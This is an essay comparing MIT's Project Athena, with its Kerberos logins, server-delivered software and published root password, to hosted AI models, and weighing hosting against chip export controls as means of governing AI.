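# Keeping AI models on the provider's servers as a means of governing them: what the Athena comparison shows

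## What was Project Athena, and what did its servers control?

Companies that build the most capable AI models mostly keep them on their own servers, and customers use them over a network. The question is how much control this gives those companies and their governments over where AI capabilities run, and whether it is comparable to the control that comes from controlling AI chips. Project Athena, an older system, is a good test case. A small staff at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used it to run a campus of computers from central servers.

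The weights of an AI model are the file of learned numbers that makes up the trained model. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs. A hosted model runs only on servers that its provider chooses, so users send requests and receive outputs but not the weights. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download and run. Tooling is the software around a model that lets it act, such as agent programs, code execution, search and connections to other systems. Compute controls are rules on who may buy, hold or rent the advanced chips that train and run AI.

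### Scale and staffing

MIT launched Project Athena in May 1983 with the computer makers Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) and IBM, which paid for most of it. The project eventually cost around $100 million, according to *Looking back at Project Athena*, a 2018 MIT News retrospective. Its purpose was teaching. In 1983 a student could earn a science or engineering degree at MIT without ever touching a computer, because research grants paid for nearly all the machines on campus and restricted their use.

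The first phase used computers that the two sponsors already sold. In *Lessons learned at Project Athena* (1986), Jerome Saltzer, the project's technical director, counted 50 time-sharing computers, each serving many people at once, and 150 IBM personal computers. Meanwhile, his group was designing a system of workstations that would get their files and services from servers over the campus network. Workstations were desktop machines more powerful than the personal computers of the day. The project switched to the new system in the summer of 1987.

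The number of workstations then rose quickly. Students and faculty had 458 in February 1988, according to *Project Athena Facilities*, Saltzer's (1988) report to the faculty. By November they had 722. Esfahany, in *MIT's Project Athena advances distributed computing*, puts the network at 1,031 machines in February 1990. When the research phase ended on 30 June 1991, Athena had about 1,300 workstations and 11,000 registered users, of whom more than 3,500 logged in on a given day. These figures are from *Project Athena*, a 1992 account by Arfman and Roden, who were IBM's manager for the project and MIT's manager of its operations. MIT then made the system part of its ordinary computing services. Athena still had over 1,300 workstations in 1999 and remains in limited use today, although the public computer rooms closed during the COVID-19 pandemic.

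How small was the small staff? Arfman and Roden give 25 full-time support employees for the whole MIT installation, or one for every 52 workstations. Sites without Athena's software were reporting one for every 10 to 25. They also offered a formula for planning such a system:

staff = W/500 + U/1,000 + C/15 + A/50 + L/25 + V

Here W is the number of workstations, U users, C clusters (rooms or groups of machines), A supported applications, L software licences and V operating systems from different vendors. MIT's numbers give 2.6 + 11 + 2.7 + 4 + 1.6 + 4, or about 26 employees. Another 500 workstations would have required only one more employee, whereas handling users' accounts, training and questions took eleven.

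The close match between 26 and 25 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Arfman and Roden adjusted their estimates after seeing figures from MIT and five other universities. The formula also leaves out the people who ran the network and anyone who wrote applications, and the comparison with other sites relies on what customers happened to report. In early 1988, about 150 workstations were in the offices of Athena's own staff, consultants and operators, so many more than 25 people worked on the system while it was being built. Still, a gap of two to five times is large enough that some imprecise counting would not erase it. Arfman and Roden thought the design became worthwhile at around 150 workstations.

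### One login, step by step

When a student typed a username at a public workstation, the workstation sent the name, without a password, to Kerberos, the service that verified identities on the network. *Kerberos* (Steiner, Neuman and Schiller, 1988) describes the exchange that followed.

Kerberos looked up the name in its database and generated a random key for the session. It then made a ticket, a block of data containing the student's name, the workstation's network address, the time, a lifetime and a copy of the session key. It encrypted the ticket so that only one other program, the ticket-granting service, could read it. Finally it encrypted the whole reply with a key that it derived from the student's password. If {x}K means "x encrypted with the key K", the workstation received

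{session key, {ticket}K-service}K-student

The workstation prompted for the password only at this point. Only the right password produced the key that opened the reply. The password never crossed the network, and the workstation erased it from memory as soon as it had the ticket.

That first ticket was good only for obtaining others. The file store, the post office and the other services each required a separate ticket, which the workstation obtained in the background by presenting the first one to the ticket-granting service. With every ticket, the workstation sent a fresh proof of possession containing the student's name, the network address and the current time, encrypted with the session key. A server accepted the proof only if the time was within a few minutes of its own clock, which stopped anyone from copying a ticket off the network and using it later. In 1988 a ticket lasted eight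 hours. After it expired, the next program that needed one failed, and the student had to type the password again.

Kerberos verified the student's identity, and a second service, Hesiod, listed where things were. A typical query was which file server held the assignments for the economics class (Saltzer, *Evolution to the Athena Workstation Model*). Hesiod contained nothing secret. It ran on the same system that turns internet names into addresses, and MIT rebuilt its records once a day and loaded them overnight (Bushnell and Ramm 1998). Their paper, *Anatomy of an Athena Workstation*, is the fullest description of the mature system, and both were systems programmers on the Athena team.

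Once the workstation had the address from Hesiod and a ticket from Kerberos, it could attach the student's locker. A locker was a named storage area on a file server that, once attached, appeared to be part of the workstation's own disk. Each student's home directory and each large software package was a locker. To use a package, the student typed "add" and the locker's name. The workstation then attached the locker and added its programs to the list of commands the student could run.

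The program then ran on the workstation's own processor and memory. People often describe Athena as a thin-client system, which is true in the loose sense that its workstations depended on servers for their software. In the strict sense, a thin client's programs also run on the server, and the workstations' programs did not. Arfman and Roden called the workstations "dataless" because users' files were stored elsewhere and they could use any workstation. In the dial-up service, however, programs ran centrally on a handful of machines that many people shared remotely.

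At logout the workstation wrote zeros over the file that held the tickets, deleted it and normally detached the lockers. Then, whenever nobody was logged in, a script called "reactivate" stopped leftover processes, reset the list of local accounts, compared many of the files on the disk with master copies and replaced any that someone had changed. Bushnell and Ramm called the whole scheme serial reuse, meaning that one person at a time had complete control of the machine, which cleaned itself before the next person took over.

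### Updates from the system packs

The same script kept the software current. Athena's operating system and its own programs were stored in special lockers called system packs. In 1988 most of this software was on 15 server computers, which Saltzer said saved disk space and let the staff update it with one central change instead of visiting every workstation. By 1998 one pack held a nearly untouched copy of the vendor's operating system, and another held the programs that MIT had built or modified. Each workstation's disk also held some of this software, but for much of the rest it held only links to the packs.

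To issue a new release, the staff placed new packs on the servers and changed the Hesiod entry that specified which packs workstations should use. The reactivate script on an idle workstation found the new entry and scheduled the update for later, because hundreds of machines updating together would have overloaded the file servers and left students with nowhere to log in. At the scheduled time, the workstation attached the new packs and ran a script from them that copied the necessary files to the local disk and restarted the machine. Full releases came once a year, with patches in between. Bushnell and Ramm report that a tiny percentage of machines failed in a major update and had to be fixed by hand.

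None of this had to be fast. Saltzer had observed in 1986 that most software changes slowly, so Athena needed a mechanism that would "make update inevitable", after which the staff could wait. According to his notes for a later talk, *Lessons from Project Athena* (1988), Unix, the operating system Athena used, normally needed about one expert per machine, but Athena had to manage with one per hundred machines. The staff therefore could not tailor machines individually ("The exceptions kill you," he wrote) or diagnose faults. If a workstation malfunctioned, the rule was to reload its software without looking for the cause, and to call hardware repair if that failed.

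Central updating had drawbacks. A mistake in a release would reach every user, as Arfman and Roden warned, so testing became a large part of the staff's work. New versions of the vendors' systems also arrived late, partly because MIT would not make major changes during a term.

### The published root password

A server that receives a request over a network needs some way to identify the user. It can accept whatever username the sending machine reports. It can first check that the machine belongs to the organisation, and then accept the username. Or it can require the user to prove their identity for every service, whatever machine the request comes from. Steiner and colleagues explain that Athena had to require proof every time, because users had complete control of their workstations and could even start them from their own tapes. The network could not be trusted either, because users could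 listen to its traffic and send messages with forged addresses, as Neuman and Steiner point out in *Authentication of Unknown Entities on an Insecure Network of Untrusted Workstations*.

On a Unix machine, the root password gives full control, so administrators normally guard it. MIT printed the root password of Athena's public workstations in the documentation. "We make no secret of the root password on our workstations," Steiner and colleagues wrote, reasoning that a determined person sitting at the machine could break in anyway. Secrecy would have protected very little, because no server relied on the workstation being intact. Publishing the password also made the machines more useful, since many Unix functions work only for root.

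Athena had to change its file service to follow this principle. It used Sun Microsystems' Network File System, which sorted workstations into trusted and untrusted. An untrusted workstation couldn't open any files, while a trusted one could act as any user and open nearly every file on the server. The root passwords were in the manual, so any student could have impersonated other users this way. The Athena staff therefore rewrote part of Sun's software and connected it to Kerberos.

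Someone could still alter the login program on a public workstation so that it recorded the next person's password. In 1988, Steiner and colleagues could only make this difficult, and they suggested that users might one day carry a smartcard to do the encryption. Ten years later, Bushnell and Ramm accepted the risk as part of having unsupervised hardware.

On the shared dial-up machines, by contrast, the staff kept the root password secret and maintained the machines with great care. Each machine held many people's tickets and programs at the same time, and anyone with root access could have reached all of them.

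### What the servers controlled and what they did not

The first thing the servers controlled was identity. Twice a year the registrar sent a list of enrolled undergraduates, and the new names were added to a central database. A student who signed up then had an account on every service within a day. Students without an account could not get the tickets they needed to use mail and file storage. Withdrawing a user's authentication was slower, because a ticket stayed valid until it expired, although each server could still apply its own rules about what the ticket's holder could do. *Kerberos Authentication and Authorization System* (Miller, Neuman and colleagues, 1988) listed revoking authentication in the middle of a session only as something that MIT might want in future.

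The servers also managed files and shared equipment. A file server controlled who could read a locker and who could change it, so a class could read its instructor's programs but not tamper with them. By the early 1990s the printing service gave each user a quota of 1,200 free pages a year.

The servers' control over software was real but limited. The staff decided what the standard version of the system was, and on public workstations the reactivate script undid any departure from it. But about a third of the workstations in 1991 were private, and their owners could switch off the script's corrections and change what they liked. People also ran software that was not part of the standard version. *Project Athena's Model of Computation*, by Balkovich, Parmelee and Saltzer, set out the 1985 design, which promised an open system to which anyone could add software. By 1998 even informal student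 groups could easily get a locker and fill it with their own programs without coordinating with the central staff.

The servers did not control what a user did with a program after it arrived, including whether the user kept a copy. The program ran on a machine whose root password the user could look up, and the user could run it on any data and for any purpose. Saltzer did tell the faculty that Athena was for educational use by contract and by policy, and a statement of "Principles of Responsible Use" hung in the public workstation rooms. Those rules depended on people obeying them and on the university disciplining people who did not.

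Under the 1985 design, a person could use a workstation without logging in and run anything stored on it. Kerberos could deny them only the network services that required authorization. In practice, the workstations of 1988 needed the network to work because so much of their software was on the servers. Saltzer regarded this dependence as temporary and expected a later generation of workstations to run without a network connection.

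### Why MIT built it this way

Lerman and Saltzer (1987) recorded the reasons in *Technical Objectives and Requirements*, which rated each requirement from 0 (not needed) to 3 (essential to the project's success). The requirements rated 3 included updating the standard software without visiting every workstation, keeping operational and administrative effort to a minimum, and bringing the cost of the whole system below 10 percent of tuition by September 1990. A university that hoped to equip every student on that budget could not send a technician to every workstation.

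The other motive was uniformity. Lerman and Saltzer wanted students who learned an editor in one course to find the same editor in the next, on either sponsor's hardware, and they wanted instructors to be able to assume that every student had the same tools. Central distribution was the practical way to keep a thousand machines alike, and it served users' convenience at least as much as the staff's authority.

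The requirements do not include restricting dangerous software. The section on protection covers the privacy of students' files, tampering with public libraries, the reliability of senders' names on mail, and the accuracy of printing accounts. The requirement closest to a limit on who could run a program was respect for the licences of commercial packages, which scored 2.5. The programs were text editors, compilers, spreadsheets and simulations of airfoils and bridges. The only component under a government restriction was the encryption in Kerberos, which needed an export licence.

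Athena's security was intentionally modest. Miller and colleagues wrote that the main risks were unauthorized use of resources, damage to the integrity of the system or of people's work, and browsing private files. They considered Athena unsuitable for bank transactions, classified government data, student grades or the control of dangerous experiments.

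## Is a hosted AI model arranged like Athena?

A hosted AI model differs from Athena in what users receive, which is the point that matters most for control. Athena's servers gave students working copies of programs, whereas the provider of a hosted model sends its users only outputs.

The comparison partly holds. The provider of a hosted model checks who is sending each request, as Kerberos did for Athena's services, and can update the software for everyone from one place. Parts of Athena also worked like a hosted model. A student using the print service sent a request and got a result without ever receiving the program that produced it, and the quota of free pages resembles the limits that AI providers set on how many requests a customer may send. But Athena's servers did give out the programs that students came to use, such as compilers and simulations, which were kept in lockers.

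### Time-sharing as the closer ancestor

A hosted AI model is arranged more like a time-shared computer than like Athena. On the time-shared computers that MIT used before the workstations arrived, many people typed at terminals while their programs ran on one central machine. Unix has separate permissions for reading and running a program file, so the administrator of a time-shared machine could let people run a program without letting them copy it. That distinction meant little on Athena, because a workstation had to read a program over the network to run it.

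Thin clients in the strict sense kept the time-sharing arrangement and added better screens. An X terminal, a type of thin client popular in the early 1990s, displayed windows and passed on keystrokes and mouse movements while the programs ran on remote computers. A browser window open on a hosted model does a similar job. A hosted model is more restrictive than time-sharing, though, because people on a time-shared computer could usually write and run their own programs, while a hosted model's basic service accepts only inputs to a program the provider chose.

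Athena's lockers were closer to a licensed download than to a hosted model. The staff could decide who received a commercial package, but after delivery they depended on the user to respect the licence. They also made little effort to withdraw old software. According to *Anatomy of an Athena Workstation*, they kept earlier versions of the system online for "a reasonable approximation of forever", and the oldest version still online in 1998 dated from 1989.

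### Shevlane's case for structured access

In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, set out the theory behind keeping a model on a server for safety reasons. At the time, AI researchers mostly debated which models, code and methods to publish. Shevlane thought they should be asking how to arrange people's access to the technology.

Shevlane's argument starts from the fact that software is both information and a tool. People can inspect, copy and share a file of weights. On the right computer, they can also use it to write an essay or sort social media posts by political category. A developer can publish the information, or keep it and let people use the tool, much as a keycard opens only certain rooms in a building. Structured access is Shevlane's term for letting people use the tool at arm's length while preventing them from copying or altering it.

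This requires use controls, which govern who may use the model and for what. Some are in the software, such as a filter on outputs or training that leaves out a dangerous ability, and others are procedural. For example, a developer that does not want its language model to give medical diagnoses could remove medical text from the training data, or it could vet its customers and turn away anyone who wants the model for diagnosis. Vetting leaves the model's medical knowledge available for other purposes.

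The developer also has to control modification and reproduction, because otherwise users can get around the controls on use. Anyone with the weights can retrain the model until it learns what the developer left out. Anyone with the training code and data can train a new version without the restrictions and share it with people the developer would have refused.

Shevlane argues that a developer cannot publish most of a model and hold back only the dangerous part, because there is "no sweet spot" where a user knows enough to achieve only the beneficial ends. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers built in 2019. Its outputs were often offensive, so the researchers released the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. The release could not produce any text on its own, but users who found a substitute for the missing code online had the whole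 chatbot, offensive outputs included. OpenAI had a similar problem in 2019 when it initially released only the smaller versions of its GPT-2 model, which were less able to write convincing fake news but also worse at everything else. A developer also cannot take back what it has published or stop recipients from passing it on.

DialoGPT is an easy case for Shevlane because the missing code took little work to replace. Withholding part of a model works much better when that part is expensive to reproduce, as weights are. A company can describe a model's design in detail, and outsiders still can't run it without the weights. But then they can't use the model at all, for good or bad purposes, unless the company offers it through a server, as Shevlane recommends.

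He did consider structured access for software on the user's own hardware, and described several techniques:

- The developer can require a licence key that expires.
- It can train a smaller imitation of the model, which hides the original's structure and is harder to retrain.
- It can add extra weights that make no difference until someone modifies them, at which point the model's performance changes drastically.
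- It can train the model to perform well only with a secret key, and keep that key in trusted hardware.

Shevlane still called local deployment "an uphill struggle", because the user controls the computer and the developer cannot monitor what happens on it. Athena's staff had reasoned similarly when they published the root password. Shevlane thought local deployment was sometimes unavoidable, for example in self-driving cars, which cannot rely on an internet connection.

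A developer that keeps its model on a server can monitor requests, block people who break the rules and change the rules later. Shevlane's main example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI offered only over the internet. OpenAI treated some uses as generally safe, such as extracting keywords. It banned others, such as spam, and judged sensitive ones, such as writing social media posts, case by case. It also wanted to keep outside developers from building open-ended chatbots on GPT-3, but in November 2022 it released its own, ChatGPT. A provider can therefore relax its rules as easily as tighten them.

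The ability to change course is probably the strongest part of the argument. Shevlane, in *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, connects it to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that a technology's effects are already irreversible by the time they are apparent. A developer that finds its hosted model causing serious harm can restrict or withdraw it, but cannot do this with a file people have downloaded.

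The division between information and tool is imperfect, since a model's outputs are also information. A user who collects enough of them can train another model on them, which is called distillation. Shevlane recognized this and suggested limiting the number of queries. He also acknowledged that many academic labs could not afford to host their models, and proposed a shared organisation to do it for them. To the objection that structured access centralizes power in the developers, he replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules.

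People who can download a model may still be unable to run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimated that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, on local hardware in early 2025 took at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, at about $25,000 each, even with the weights stored at reduced precision. At the original precision, the model needed eleven chips, or twelve to use its full context length (the most text it can handle at once). Many people could not afford to buy that many chips, but they could rent them, and some smaller models ran on a personal computer. Cost is a poor substitute for use controls because it excludes poor users whatever their purpose, and a developer cannot adjust it after publishing the weights.

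### Six arrangements compared

Several arrangements lie between an open download and a model on its developer's own servers. The table shows what the supplier (the AI developer or, for Athena, MIT's central staff) can still do under each.

| Arrangement | Refuse a user? | Log use? | Alter the software later? | Withdraw it? | Prevent copying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight download | No | No | No, since users can ignore new versions | No | No |
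| Local copy with a licence key | Yes, if the key check holds | Barely | Only if users install updates | When the key expires, if the check holds | Weakly |
| Athena-style delivery | Only at delivery | Deliveries at most | Yes, on public workstations | From the servers, but not from users' own copies | No |
| Encrypted weights in sealed hardware on the customer's premises | The customer as a whole, but not its individual users | Not the prompts | Yes | Yes, if the machine has to stay connected | Yes, if the hardware protection holds |
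| Model hosted by a cloud partner | Through the partner | Through the partner | Yes, with the partner's cooperation | Yes, with the partner's cooperation | Yes against users, but the partner needs trust or sealed hardware |
| Model hosted by its developer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, apart from weight theft and distillation |

A licence key gives weak control because the program that checks it runs on the user's machine. A skilled user can remove the check and block any reports the program sends to its vendor. Athena-style delivery is even weaker at preventing copying.

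### Sealed hardware on the customer's premises

Some customers want a proprietary model but do not want to send their data to its developer. Google sells them Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, which puts its Gemini models in the customer's own building. For the internet-connected version, Google Cloud says the customer buys a particular Dell server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, gives Google its identification details and waits for a Google technician to install the software. This version supports one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is not among Google's strongest.

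The model runs inside confidential virtual machines. These use features of the processor to encrypt a program's memory while the program runs, so that even the server's owner should not be able to read the weights. Google uses remote attestation to check that nobody has tampered with the software around the model. The hardware produces signed evidence of what software it is running, and a distant service checks it. The server must stay in contact with Google for these checks. If the connection fails for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the virtual machines shut down until it returns.

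Athena's designers checked the user instead of the machine. Google requires proof from the machine that it is intact, and this scheme fails if the owner gains full control of the machine.

Sealed hardware keeps most of Shevlane's controls on modification and reproduction but gives up much of the control over use. Google manages the software and could presumably disable a server by refusing to attest it. However, the product's selling point, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*, is that customers keep all their data on their own premises. Google therefore should not see the prompts, and it cannot block a user for misuse it does not see. Any restrictions Google trained into the model still apply, but monitoring is up to the customer.

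Google also offers an air-gapped version, which has no connection to the internet. SC Media lists several Singapore government agencies among the early adopters of the product. An air-gapped machine cannot check in with Google every half hour, so Google would need another way to withdraw the model, such as an expiring licence or access to the building.

A cloud partner can operate the same equipment. Cirrascale (2026), an American cloud company, announced in April that it would run Gemini for customers in its own data centres. Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers, said that the company adds software that lets customers set limits for their own users, according to Network World's *Cirrascale to offer on-prem Google Gemini models* (2026). The company also told Network World that, to prevent theft, the model is kept in memory and never on a hard drive, and the machine turns itself off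 if anyone intrudes. These are a seller's claims about its own product. Google's specification for the connected version includes drives for the virtual machines' data, so Cirrascale may only mean that no readable copy of the weights reaches a disk.

### Where the tooling runs

An AI agent is a model with tooling around it, and the tooling is often on a different machine from the weights. People install Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, on their own computers. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains what happens when someone gives Codex CLI a task.

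The program on the user's computer sends OpenAI's server the user's request, a set of instructions, a list of available tools and a description of the working folder. The server adds its own message and runs the model. The model replies with either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as a command that reads a file. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it on the user's computer, adds the result to the earlier text and sends everything to the server again. This repeats until the model gives a final answer.

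Unlike the local tools, web search runs on OpenAI's servers. The server also returns some of the model's reasoning in encrypted form. The program stores this text and sends it back with the next request, but only the server can decrypt it.

OpenAI publishes the source code of Codex CLI, and users can connect it to any server with the same interface. That includes a server running an open-weight model on their own hardware (InfoQ, 2026). If OpenAI cut off a customer, the customer would lose OpenAI's models but keep a working agent program.

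Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, divides its tools in a similar way. Client tools, such as those for running commands and editing text, run inside the customer's application. Server tools, such as web search and code execution, run on Anthropic's machines, where one request can set off several searches without further action by the customer's program.

Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) describes how more of the tooling can now run on the provider's side. In 2023 the company's service took in text and returned text, and customers who wanted an agent had to write the rest themselves. Its newer service, Managed Agents, runs the whole agent loop on Anthropic's servers and logs every model call, tool call and result. The agent's code runs in isolated software environments called containers, which can be Anthropic's or the customer's own.

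The reasons for this are mostly practical, as they were at Athena. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how the company's engineers first put each agent and its files in a single container, which they had to repair when it stopped responding. They then separated the parts so that they could replace a failed container instead of repairing it. Athena's staff had treated faulty workstations in nearly the same way.

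Running the loop also gives the provider more control. With a local agent, the provider sees the commands the model proposes and whatever results the user's program sends back, but the user's program controls which commands run. If the provider operates the loop, it can stop an action before it happens and has its own record of the session. Customers who dislike this can still write their own loop.

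### Why tooling is easier to rebuild than weights

A basic loop takes very little code. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compared the source code of eleven agents, ten of them built for coding. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, has a core of about 100 lines and one tool, which runs commands. In spring 2026 its reported score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, was at least 74 percent. The reported scores were 77.6 percent for OpenHands, 72.7 percent for Anthropic's Claude Code and 69.1 percent for Codex, which has about 1.1 million lines of code. The agents used different models, so the scores do not isolate the effect of the tooling, but they do show that a good model can solve most of the test's problems with a core of about 100 lines. Most of the extra code in the larger products is for safety, convenience and connections to other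 software.

Barbaste and colleagues describe an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which a system automatically improved an agent that began with only a command line. The improved agent reached 71.9 percent on the same test, and the gains came from better tools, memory and the software connecting them. This is evidence that good tooling still matters, but also that a competitor can produce it automatically.

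Tooling can also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's engineers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished tasks too early when it was running out of room for text, so they added a feature that reset its context. Claude Opus 4.5 did not have the problem, so the feature became useless.

A programmer cannot work out a model's weights from a description of what the model does. Producing them requires a training run that needs large amounts of data and computing power.

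An accident in 2026 tested this difference. On 31 March, Anthropic released a routine update to Claude Code that included an internal debugging file. The file pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage with the program's full source code, nearly 2,000 files and 500,000 lines, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). Within hours, people had copied it across GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release. The company had also exposed an early version of the program in February 2025, according to Nolan's *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (2026).

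Anthropic made about 8,100 takedown requests for the code, according to heise online's *Claude Code Leak*, but soon narrowed them to just under a hundred. Meanwhile, a developer used OpenAI's Codex to rewrite the core of the program in another programming language and published the result as Claw Code. Its creators said it contained none of Anthropic's files. The original code also stayed in circulation. Barbaste and colleagues based their analysis of Claude Code, published in July, on a copy of it.

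AI companies disagree about whether to hide their tooling. OpenAI and Mistral develop their coding agents in the open. Google did the same with Gemini CLI, then announced a successor whose source code it does not publish. The Anthropic leak revealed unreleased features and gave competitors a detailed look at a successful product, but it did not expose Claude's weights. Anyone who ran the leaked program or Claw Code still had to connect it to a model, and Claude was available only from servers that Anthropic or its partners controlled.

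## What makes computing hardware controllable, and do hosted models share those properties?

Weights are useless without chips to run them on, so a government that cannot control a model may still be able to control the hardware. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips on national security grounds with a rule of 7 October 2022, according to *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS is the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls.

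Chips and hosted models are controllable for some of the same reasons, since in both cases a few companies hold something scarce and can refuse to supply it. But a hosted model has these properties only while its weights stay on the server, because anyone who obtains them can copy them, which isn't possible with a chip.

### Why chips are easier to control than software

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, set out the case for governing AI through hardware. AI development needs data, algorithms and computing power, which people in the field call compute. Data and algorithms are information, and so is a finished model, which means that many people can use them at once and share them at little cost. Chips are physical objects. Sastry and colleagues identify four properties that make them a good point of control:

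- They are detectable. Training or running leading models at scale often takes thousands of specialized chips in a large data centre that uses a great deal of power.
- They are excludable. A supplier can keep a chip from someone by not delivering it.
- They are quantifiable. Officials can count chips and measure how much computing each one does.
- They come from a concentrated supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most leading AI chips, and Nvidia designs most of them. A government with influence over a few companies can affect nearly the whole supply.

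According to Sastry and colleagues, these properties can help governments with visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility means knowing who is developing and using advanced AI, which a government could learn from an international chip registry or by making cloud companies report large training runs. Allocation means influencing who builds which systems and when, for example by giving researchers chips for beneficial projects. Enforcement means making people comply with rules. Manufacturers could limit how many chips a buyer can connect at high speed, so that nobody could assemble enough for a huge training run. Chips could also be designed to block such a run until several parties agreed to it.

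Many of these mechanisms do not exist yet, and some need basic research. Sastry and colleagues disagreed about which would be desirable. They recommended exempting small-scale computing, to protect privacy and avoid burdening people who pose little risk.

Today's export controls on chips mostly act at the moment of sale. Once the buyer has the chip, the supplier has little technical control over it, just as Athena's staff had little control over a program that a student had copied from a locker. Sastry and colleagues discuss hardware that a regulator could restrict remotely after the sale. Using such a chip would depend on continuing permission, as using a hosted model does.

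### Hosted weights against the same four properties

A hosted service is easy to detect because its provider advertises it, runs it in large data centres and knows which account sent each request. The weights are very hard to detect. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up about one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a credit card. One copy can run on as few as 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which with their servers draw roughly 20 kilowatts, about as much as three home chargers for electric cars. An inspector who could find a data centre of 10,000 chips from its power supply would have little chance of finding these 16.

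Sastry and colleagues say that it is much harder to keep people away from trained models than from chips. That is true of models as files, but access to a hosted model can be restricted like access to hardware, because the weights are on physical machines in locked buildings. The provider can also exclude people far more precisely than a chip seller can, by refusing a single account or request. This control, however, depends on keeping the weights secret, whereas most countries would be unable to manufacture chips even if the designs leaked.

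Providers measure use of their models precisely because they charge by the token, a piece of text usually shorter than a word. But a token count is less useful to a regulator than a chip count. The amount of computing power someone has roughly indicates how large a model they can train, but the number of tokens they buy indicates little about the harm they could do. One correct answer about how to spread a pathogen could do more harm than a million marketing emails. The token count also exists only in the provider's records. A government can check a company's stated number of chips against shipping documents and electricity use, but it would have to audit the provider to check the token count.

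The supply of AI models is concentrated, but much less so than the supply of computing hardware. A handful of companies make the strongest models, and rivals often match a leading model within months, whereas no company has matched ASML's best chipmaking machines after years of trying. The supply of models is concentrated partly because few organisations can afford enough chips to train a leading one.

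Hosted models therefore have the first three properties, but these depend on the provider's cooperation and security, and they have the fourth only weakly. On this test alone, chips look like the better means of control. But Sastry and colleagues chose these properties to explain what is distinctive about chips, so hosting was unlikely to compare well. Four other properties matter to anyone using the control: how fast it works, how precise it is, whether it is reversible, and what happens when it fails.

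### Speed, precision, reversibility and the cost of failure

A provider can close an account in minutes, and the customer immediately loses access to the model. An export control affects only future deliveries, so chips that Chinese companies bought before October 2022 kept working. Its effect grows over several years as new generations of chips come out that the buyer cannot get. Export controls are therefore a poor response to an emergency, although they may be a good way to slow a rival's progress.

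Hosting is also more precise than export controls, because a provider sees each request and can refuse any it recognizes as harmful. Export officials can distinguish between countries, companies, types of chip and quantities, and they can attach conditions. In January 2026, for example, BIS published terms in the Federal Register for licensing some chip exports to China. Shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half of what its maker shipped to customers in the United States, and the recipient had to screen its own customers to prevent unauthorized remote access. But conditions like these don't let officials see what a chip is computing.

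A provider can easily reverse its decisions, since it can restore an account as quickly as it closed it. A government can easily repeal export controls too, but by then buyers may have turned to other suppliers or begun making their own chips. Sastry and colleagues list this kind of decoupling among the risks of compute controls. Under both systems, being too permissive is harder to undo than being too strict. A government cannot easily recall exported chips, though they will eventually become obsolete or, unlike published or stolen weights, wear out.

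Chips have their clearest advantage over hosted models when a control fails, because a chip regulator can tolerate repeated small losses but a provider cannot tolerate a single theft. If smugglers obtain 5 percent of the chips that a rule was meant to stop, they have 5 percent of the computing power and have to smuggle again to get more. If thieves have a 5 percent chance of copying a model's weights, the expected loss is also 5 percent, but they get either nothing or the whole model, which they can then give to anyone.

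Someone who steals a model's weights still needs chips to run them, which is the main reason to treat hosting and compute controls as complements. Hosting keeps most people from getting the weights, and compute controls could limit how much anyone could use a stolen copy.

### Cloud providers as the meeting point

The same companies often control access to both computing hardware and hosted models. Amazon, Microsoft and Google own large numbers of AI chips, rent them to customers, and also offer hosted models. Heim, Fist and colleagues, in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), proposed that governments use such companies as intermediaries. Cloud providers would protect the models and data on their machines, keep records of large uses of computing power, verify what customers were doing, and act against customers who broke the rules.

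A cloud provider can do some of this without reading its customers' data. Heim, Fist and colleagues argue that it already has most of the information it needs. It can estimate how much computing a job used and whether the job was training or inference, but it usually cannot tell what the model was for. The company that hosts a model sees the requests and answers, but not the computing that its customers do elsewhere. A company that both provides cloud computing and hosts models, such as Google with Gemini, could combine the two kinds of information.

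Renting a chip resembles using a hosted model, and buying a chip resembles downloading the weights. The owner of a rented chip can see how much the customer uses it and can end the rental at any time. For a government that wants to control computing power, rental should therefore be safer than sale, provided that somebody checks the customers. Yet for years US rules restricted sales more tightly than rentals. A Chinese company needed a licence to buy the most advanced Nvidia chips but could rent the same chips in another country.

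The legal basis for remote chip rental dates to January 2009, when BIS concluded in an advisory opinion that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its export rules. It reaffirmed this in 2014 (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). At the time, neither the chips nor the rentals had much to do with AI. By August 2026, after the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3 had drawn attention to the practice, a US agency was mapping how Chinese AI companies legally rented Nvidia chips overseas (Stanciuc, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, 2026). American officials also suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company, of selling Chinese companies remote access to US chips (McQue, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, 2026).

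### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of this gap with an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. The rule came into force on 19 November 2026. It was meant to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions through data centres in third countries, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). US agencies now call AI "Super Intelligence", following an executive order.

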